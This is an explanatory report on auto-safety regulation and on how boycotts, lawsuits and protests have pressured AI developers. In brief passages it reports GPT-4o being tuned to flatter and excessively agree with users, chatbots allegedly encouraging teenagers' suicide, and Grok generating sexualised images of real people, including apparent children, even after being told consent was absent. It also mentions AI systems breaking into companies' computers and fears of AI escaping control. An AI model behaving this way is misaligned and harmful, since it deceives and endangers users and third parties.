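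The scandal therefore probably affected the strength of the law more than its existence. After 22 March, a senator who voted to weaken the bill would have seemed to side with a company that had hired detectives to investigate a witness. It is impossible to be sure, because Congress might have strengthened the bill anyway because so many people were dying. Car makers had started adding safety devices, partly for fear of regulation. Voluntary measures can prevent strict rules, but the industry started very late.

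### What the law could do that publicity could not

The law applied to every new car, domestic or imported. Ford had worried in 1956 that it would spend money on safety while its competitors spent theirs on style. Under a common standard, no company had to fear losing customers to a competitor that saved money by leaving out the required equipment.

Companies also had to notify owners and the government when they found a safety defect. Publicity about the Corvair had reached some owners of older cars only by chance, while the notices went to owners of affected cars, including owners of models no journalist had written about.

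Car makers still certify their own vehicles, much as chemical companies assessed themselves under Responsible Care. But NHTSA buys a sample of new models from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. This oversight is required by law, so a car maker can't avoid it by leaving an industry association.

Finally, the law created a permanent agency that could keep writing and revising standards after public attention faded. Johnson chose the physician William Haddon to run it. Haddon left in 1969 to lead IIHS, the insurers' institute that later developed the small-overlap crash test. Fifty years after the hearings, the former GM executive Robert Lutz said he disliked both Nader and his book, but that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

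### Counting the lives saved

NHTSA estimates that safety equipment covered by its standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019 (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, the source of the estimate, covers cars, vans and light trucks. It combines the agency's evaluations of how well each technology works with cost estimates, which came largely from taking the equipment apart and pricing the pieces. It counts only improvements over the equipment that every car had in 1965. By 2019 these improvements added $2,428 to the price of an average car and 239 pounds to its weight, and the study includes the cost of the extra fuel needed to carry that weight.

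Car makers would have fitted some of this equipment without a rule, so the researchers divided the results:

| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Fitted voluntarily | Credited to the standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | About 310,000 | 552,174 | More than 860,000 |
| Cost | $464 billion | $586 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| Benefits, including quality of life | $6.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion | $17.3 trillion |
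| Economic benefits only | $1.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion |

NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with saving all 860,000 lives, although the study attributes 64 percent of that total to them.

Even the 64 percent depends on a questionable assumption. Suppose that 30 percent of new cars have a device when NHTSA proposes to require it, 50 percent have it a year later, and all of them have it the year after that. The study assumes that without the rule the share would have stayed at 30 percent forever. It therefore credits the standard with 20 percentage points in the first year and 70 from then on, even if the device was already spreading quickly by itself. Simons and colleagues also point out an error in the other direction. Some early devices may not have met the eventual standard, but the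 study counts them as if they did.

The standards would still be worth their cost if they were responsible for only half the benefits that the study attributes to them. Those benefits would be about nine times the full cost, or nearly twice on the narrower economic measure, which leaves out the value people place on staying alive and healthy.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more fundamental objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that people who feel better protected drive less carefully. Using data from before the standards, he projected what the death rate would have been without them and found that the actual rate was about the same. He concluded that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were dying, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. If he was right, most of NHTSA's evaluations would miss the problem, because they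 compare how people fare in crashes with and without a piece of equipment and do not count additional crashes caused by bolder driving.

Critics replied that Peltzman's projection depended heavily on the choice of variables, and that his totals included vehicles that didn't have to meet the standards. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), Crandall and Graham found some signs of riskier driving but a large net saving of lives. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav looked for the effect in states that required people to wear seat belts. Deaths inside cars fell, though by less than the government had claimed, and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly. Peltzman's effect may well exist, but the evidence since 1975 suggests it is much too small to cancel the benefits.

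### The revolt against the interlock

In 1974, the public turned against a device introduced under the 1966 law it had supported. Few people wore seat belts, so NHTSA wanted cars to protect occupants automatically. As an alternative to airbags, it let car makers fit 1974 models with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting.

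The interlock infuriated drivers, and many disconnected it. Unlike most earlier standards, which required no action from drivers, it interrupted them every time they got into the car. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. The interlock had made more people wear their belts, so public pressure had ended a requirement that made people safer.

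### Three decades of argument over airbags

In 1969, NHTSA first proposed a rule that would lead to airbags. According to a book summary from NCJRS, a US government reference service, GM joined the rest of the industry in trying to block the idea between 1974 and 1977. NHTSA, by then headed by Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Nader's, ordered car makers to install airbags or automatic belts, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981.

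The insurer State Farm challenged the cancellation in court, since it paid claims when people were hurt. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified the cancellation. The next year Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, restored the requirement but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Car makers then spent heavily on campaigns for state belt laws. Too few states passed laws that met her conditions, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

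Many people probably died because of the delay, though the industry's doubts about airbags had some basis. Some early models inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults in minor crashes. The belt laws that car makers had promoted as a way to avoid airbags also proved very valuable. Belt use rose from less than 15 percent in 1983 to more than 80 percent in 2007. In an earlier study, which Canis summarises, NHTSA estimated that belts had saved 329,715 lives by 2012 and frontal airbags 42,856. Belts had been in cars much longer, so the comparison isn't quite fair to airbags. But a good part of the benefit that the agency attributes to car standards depended on state police ticketing people who didn't wear their belts.

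### From standards to recalls

The law that ended the interlock also made manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), see the same preference throughout NHTSA's history, with courts and politicians liking recalls but distrusting rules that told a whole industry what to build. Recalls were also easier to defend, because NHTSA could point to a part that had already failed, whereas for a new standard it had to persuade a court that its predictions about cars not yet built were sound. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing new standards and was concentrating on recalls.

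Recalls are a weaker tool because they deal with harm after cars are on the road, and many owners never respond. Canis reports that owners or dealers completed only 67 percent of the repairs in recalls between 2010 and 2014. In January 2021, more than five years after NHTSA ordered the replacement of defective Takata airbags, nearly 16 million of them were still in cars. Mashaw and Harfst say that recalls have no demonstrable effect on road safety as a whole.

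When NHTSA returned to writing standards around 2000, it mostly required equipment that car makers were already installing. By 2007, for example, about half of new light trucks and a fifth of new cars had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA did not make it compulsory until the 2012 models. Mashaw and Harfst think such technologies might have become nearly universal anyway.

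Simons and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, crediting the standards with 69 percent of the lives saved in 2019, a larger share than in the early decades. The accounts differ mainly because Simons and colleagues assume that equipment stops spreading voluntarily once NHTSA proposes a rule. Mashaw and Harfst's assumption seems more realistic for stability control, which had been spreading quickly, so the standards' recent contribution is probably smaller than Simons and colleagues estimate. A rule still reaches the cheapest models, whose buyers might otherwise have waited years for the equipment.

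The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed that the agency had retreated, telling a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. Counting rules can't settle the question, though, because a rule that forces companies to invent something counts the same as one that confirms what they already do.

### The dispute over automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016, 20 car makers agreed with NHTSA and IIHS to fit it to at least 95 percent of their new vehicles by set dates, with outside organisations checking their progress. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so.

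It also required very little braking. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a single test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, and it didn't have to detect pedestrians. Many current systems do much better, partly because IIHS has since introduced harder tests.

In 2021 Congress ordered the government to set a binding standard. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires that, from September 2029, cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Pedestrians have much to gain. People outside vehicles, who have no say in which car a driver buys, made up 34 percent of road deaths in 2018, up from 20 percent in 2000.

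Toyota, Volkswagen and the industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, were among those that asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking standard, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA made only limited changes, and the Alliance sued in January 2025. The Alliance's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology, and that only one of the vehicles NHTSA tested could stop in the required distance. The Alliance would prefer the European standard, which accepts a system that makes a collision less severe without preventing it. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new Trump administration reviewed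 the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. It explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that current systems still have trouble at high speeds and in poor light, and that braking when nothing is there could cause crashes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that the original deadline already gave the industry more than five years to comply after the rule was published, and that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024.

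Both sides have a reasonable point. The 1966 law was meant to push companies beyond what they could already do, so the fact that cars fail the tests now is a poor reason by itself to delay a standard that applies in three years. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason is dangerous, and drivers who distrust the system may switch it off or demand its removal, as they did with the interlock. If NHTSA's estimate is right and no company improves its systems early, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 720 additional deaths over the lifetime of the cars built in that time. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

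## What public pressure has won from AI developers so far

The US government sets minimum safety standards for new cars but not for new AI systems, although some states now make the largest developers publish safety plans. People who want frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable systems) to behave differently have therefore relied mostly on boycotts, protests, publicity and lawsuits. They have won an amendment to a military contract, the return of a withdrawn model, parental controls and limits on sexualised images. No developer is known to have slowed its work on more powerful systems in response.

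### The Pentagon contract

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that decide to strike without human oversight. Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could not "in good conscience" agree, according to Farrant in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*. Talks collapsed on 27 February, and the government said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to put its models on classified networks.

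OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, and OpenAI said its contract protected the same limits. But the clauses it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and restricted only the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Critics pointed out that government agencies can buy phone-location records and fitness-app data, which AI could combine to track people on a large scale. Over the weekend, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, answered that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

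On Monday OpenAI announced new wording, set out in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including with personal information it has bought. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman told employees that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

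Public pressure almost certainly caused the amendment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract after the backlash, and companies rarely reopen a contract three days after announcing it. It is harder to say whose pressure mattered most, because within a few days customers were deleting ChatGPT, many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and one of those employees, Leo Gao, had publicly called the original restrictions "window dressing". The critics had also identified a specific gap in the wording, which gave OpenAI something definite to fix, as security researchers had done for Microsoft with Recall. The Pentagon seems to have given up little, since one of its officials told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

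The amendment is a written policy, the second step on the five-step scale, and outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon follows it. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the new language on surveillance a significant improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*), but other legal experts questioned how enforceable it was. One weakness is the word "intentionally", because American agencies have long gathered Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and they don't count this as intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also relies on software that screens requests and on its own security-cleared engineers. These may protect people better than the wording does, but the public can't verify that independently.

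The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, which stops the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Bullock pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. It also says that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board.

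The backlash did not deter other developers. Google accepted similar terms two months later. In September the Pentagon gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### How big the QuitGPT boycott was

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT began before the Pentagon deal. Activists started it after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. At that stage the organisers counted about 17,000 signatures. After the deal they claimed 1.5 million participants, then 2.5 million, and by June 4 million.

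No independent evidence confirms these totals. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott. The 4 million figure is based on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, so one person could easily be counted several times. Even if all 4 million had quit, they would have been less than half a percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

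*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the most quoted independent figure, an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. That is almost a fourfold increase, but the firm didn't publish the number of uninstalls. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day (a hypothetical rate), about four in 1,000 would have deleted it that Saturday and 996 would have kept it. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level.

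ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2 percent from the week before, though visits to its website fell 17 percent. Claude gained more than ChatGPT visibly lost. It became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. But Claude had started with a mobile audience one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's.

Some of Claude's gain lasted. Statcounter measures how many visits chatbots send to other websites. Claude's share of these visits rose from 0.92 percent in January to 2.91 percent in March, then slipped to 2.66 percent in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). ChatGPT's share fell from over 84 percent to about 77 percent in a year. Even if all of Claude's gain since January came from ChatGPT, it would explain less than a quarter of that fall. Google's Gemini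 was also growing, helped by its place in Android phones and Google's search engine.

OpenAI's revenue shows no lasting damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. Growth reportedly stalled in the autumn, but that was more than six months after the surge in uninstalls. As with most boycotts of large companies, the threat to OpenAI's reputation probably mattered more than the lost sales. The availability of other chatbots also helped the boycott, and Anthropic had even released a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot.

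The organisers had asked for much more than they got. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, they demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI partly met the demand on surveillance. The organisers have since turned to elections and brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a fund that Brockman helped set up (Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*).

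### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, pushed the company both towards safety and away from it. In April 2025, an update made the model flatter people and agree with them excessively. Many users complained that it had become unusable, and OpenAI reversed the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The reversal changed the product, the fourth step, and probably made it safer, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage delusions.

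In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without notice. People who treated GPT-4o as a companion were distraught, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the campaign's first nine days. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, though many more people complained without using the campaign's hashtag. OpenAI already had the model and could restore it cheaply, so it didn't need to see millions of people leave before doing so.

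The victory lasted six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest peaked around the retirement. OpenAI went ahead anyway, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because only paying users could choose it.

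Safety was an argument against keeping GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and families suing the company blamed GPT-4o for encouraging suicide. Yet many users wanted to keep the warmth that worried critics. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. Campaigners also objected when OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to other models, whichever one the user had picked. In October 2025 Altman promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

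Restoring GPT-4o was a real change in the product, but it probably increased the risk to some users. Apple's decision not to scan photos raised a similar problem, since in both cases the company heard most from its customers and least from the people the product might hurt. The campaigners' complaint about how OpenAI removed the model was still reasonable, because taking a companion away overnight can harm someone who depends on it. The two weeks' notice in 2026 was an improvement.

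### Chatbots and young people

Families of children who died or were harmed have pressed for stricter limits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT at length.

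| Pressure | What the company did next |
|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Announced new protections for minors at the time of the suit, and a separate model for teenagers that December |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Promised parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September |
| Reuters publishes Meta's internal rules, which let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, August 2025 | Deleted the passages, and in January 2026 suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters |
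| More suits against Character.AI, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill, September–October 2025 | Barred under-18s from open-ended conversations from 25 November |

Anyone with a test account can check these product changes. The timing suggests that the Raines' suit at least hurried OpenAI, which had run ChatGPT for almost three years without parental controls. The reason for Character.AI's ban is less clear. The ban came the day after senators introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions, and about two weeks after California passed a law on such chatbots. The company also said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it had less to lose than if it had restricted adults.

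The controls have gaps. OpenAI's parental controls work only if the teenager accepts the link to a parent's account, and a *Washington Post* columnist got around them in minutes by logging out and creating a new account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. This helps identify teenagers who lie about their age, but it inevitably misjudges some people.

Nobody outside the companies has shown that harm has fallen. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was more than a million people a week. It also said that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the test, which did not measure whether fewer people died.

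Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will hear those cases. State governments may get further. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people are the best in the industry and that it wants to work with states on common rules. The states' case against Meta showed that such a suit can end in a court order that a company can't quietly drop.

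### Grok's sexualised images

Around New Year 2026, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a large fine. On 14 January, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on its platform to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block such images elsewhere in Grok in countries where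 they were illegal.

Musk gave way on Grok within about two weeks, though he had refused to restore Twitter's old rules even when about half of its advertising revenue disappeared. Governments had more leverage than advertisers because they could block Grok in whole countries. Public anger still mattered, because victims and journalists had made the problem impossible for governments to ignore.

The change was only partly effective. Grok stopped publicly flooding X with such pictures, but when Reuters journalists tested it privately in late January, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even after they said that the person had not consented.

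### Demands to slow or stop AI development

Some campaigners fear that future systems could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Many of them want companies to stop developing more powerful models, which would be much more expensive than meeting other campaigners' demands.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. No major developer announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute organised another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, but again no developer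 made a commitment.

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, one for a week and the other for a little over two weeks. The London strikers made a more modest demand. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to pause if the other developers did. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike. At Davos in January 2026, he was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. The question closely resembled the strikers' demand, but there is no sign that they changed his mind, and his conditional answer does not by itself commit DeepMind to anything.

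Protests continued in 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. Some asked AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Anthropic itself says this could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Protesters in New York the same day were more concerned about the military's use of Claude and the risk to people's retirement savings (Wilkins,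 *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The protests did not stop the share sale, which was the largest on record.

No one has documented a change in a developer's products or safety rules that resulted from these letters, strikes or marches. The nearest thing to a concession is that some chief executives now say they support slowing down. Such statements are the first step on the scale, and their companies have kept releasing new models. The executives also made them in a year when AI systems had broken into real companies' computers, which is at least as likely an explanation as the protests.

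Published ratings have produced little more. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade developers on their safety practices. OpenAI rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a C+ a year later, and Anthropic from a C to a C+. The institute changed its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the rise. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. In 2025 the institute noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but attributed the publication to press reports about the company's restrictive exit agreements.

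Anthropic had the highest grade, partly because it had promised not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it would not help for one company to stop if competitors carried on. The grade evidently wasn't enough to make the company keep its promise.

Crash-test ratings worked much better, partly because a car buyer is choosing protection for their own family. Someone who picks a chatbot from a more careful developer is no safer from a catastrophe caused by a careless one. The grades are also based largely on documents and companies' answers to questions, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing more without making its models safer. Even so, critics can use what developers publish. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report, and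 published a short one three weeks later after criticism in the press. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking an international promise to be open about testing.

The boldest demand is now before a court in San Francisco, where four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, asked a judge on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The groups cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance of AI's future going "really,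 really badly".

The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with these dangers. The law requires them to have lost money or property, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test by spending staff time on a threat to its mission. They will find it much harder to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal safety research, as Robert Bilott did with DuPont's files on PFOA.

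## Where citizens have leverage over frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer needs customers, researchers, investors, places to put its data centres, and legislators who leave it fairly free to operate. Citizens have some influence over each of these. Whether that influence is enough to change how the developer manages risk depends largely on what citizens ask for, because some demands would cost the developer a thousand times more than others.

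### Customers

Anthropic gets most of its money from other companies. PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80 percent of its revenue in June. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. If the 80 percent share still held, other customers paid about $3.4 billion that quarter, and losing a tenth of that to a boycott would have cut the company's revenue by 2 percent. OpenAI relies more on individual subscribers, who can cancel in a minute, but the QuitGPT boycott did no visible lasting damage to its revenue.

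Business customers could pass public pressure on to AI developers, as retailers did with chemicals. They already react to price and quality. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were becoming aware of how much they spent on Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to stronger competition from other developers' models. A bank could also require independent safety tests in its contract. It has good reason to require tests for failures that would hurt the bank, such as data leaks, but much less reason to insist on safeguards against biological weapons.

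Governments buy AI too, but so far their purchases matter less than their other powers. In February, Anthropic risked a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, which was roughly what the company took in each day by the third quarter. Its revenue that quarter was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, even though the Pentagon had tried to keep its contractors from using Claude.

### Researchers and shareholders

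Because AI researchers are scarce, they can influence developers when they choose an employer as well as when they threaten to leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no examples and is praising his own strategy, but the account fits how quickly OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements. This leverage works only if some employer behaves better than the rest. Researchers who objected to military contracts had fewer places to go once most large developers had accepted similar terms.

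Since 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. The company priced them at $83, and its own part of the sale came to about $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

Shareholders nevertheless have little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The founders' company could therefore defeat a safety proposal that every other shareholder supported. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, which gives the company some protection from investors who care only about profit. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can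 overrule the trust.

Campaigners could still try to push down the share price. The average fall that King found after a boycott, 0.46 percent, would take about $7 billion off a company worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic would lose no cash, but its employees' shares would be worth less and it would find it slightly harder to raise more money. It may well need to do so, since it has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Investors counting on growth to pay for that infrastructure would probably sell more readily over a long pause in development than over a boycott.

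### Towns that refuse data centres

Developers can't train or run their models without data centres, and American local governments usually decide what can be built on a site. Opponents of data centres have used this local control effectively. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counts 833 groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) records bills for a statewide moratorium in 14 states. Maine's bill failed by one House vote.

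Later figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), which cites a count by the firm Relae.

| Quarter of 2026 | What the count covers | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Stopped after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

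Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the last row doesn't show that opposition faded. By its count, cancellations rose from seven a year earlier to 16. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

These numbers overstate the effect on AI, since a company can revive a delayed project or move a rejected one to another county. The $64 billion is only about 7 percent of what Anthropic alone has committed to infrastructure. Most of the residents are worried about water, electricity bills and noise, and a company can satisfy them by paying for its own power supply without making its models any less dangerous. A town council can veto a building, but it is poorly equipped to judge a safety test.

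### Publishing test results and pausing training

In the cost model, a company makes a real change only when doing so costs less than either refusing or making a gesture. For example, a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue might face two demands. If a boycott would drive away a tenth of its non-business revenue for six months, the threatened loss, *L*, would be $680 million.

Publishing complete safety test results might cost a company $20 million in staff time and outside checks, while a reassuring summary might cost $5 million (both figures are hypothetical). If the company would lose $680 million when outsiders saw through the summary, it would publish the full results as long as the chance of that happening was higher than (20 − 5) / 680, or about 2 percent. Campaigners could plausibly raise the chance above that level.

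Now suppose they demand a six-month pause in training stronger models, and the company keeps its present revenue but stops growing. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's figures. At that rate, the company would take in about $60 billion over the six months, compared with $34 billion under the pause. The pause would therefore cost it about $26 billion in revenue, nearly 40 times what it could lose to the boycott. Growth may slow anyway, and lost revenue is not all lost profit, but even a tenth of that cost would exceed the loss from the boycott. Better inspection wouldn't help, because the company would still lose less money by refusing the pause than by complying.

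Competition explains much of the difference. A developer can publish its tests without losing customers, but if it stops improving its models, rivals have time to win those customers over. A pause also does little for safety if rivals continue, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to stop. Its new policy requires a pause only if the company is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Several developers could each conclude that they are not in the lead.

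Pausing would hurt each developer much less if all of them did it together, because none would lose customers to the others. This is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to only one step by itself, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He argued that limiting the speed of progress requires coordination across the industry and, for some kinds of limits, government support. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. Campaigners for a pause can reply that he also describes AI improving so quickly that people might be unable to control it.

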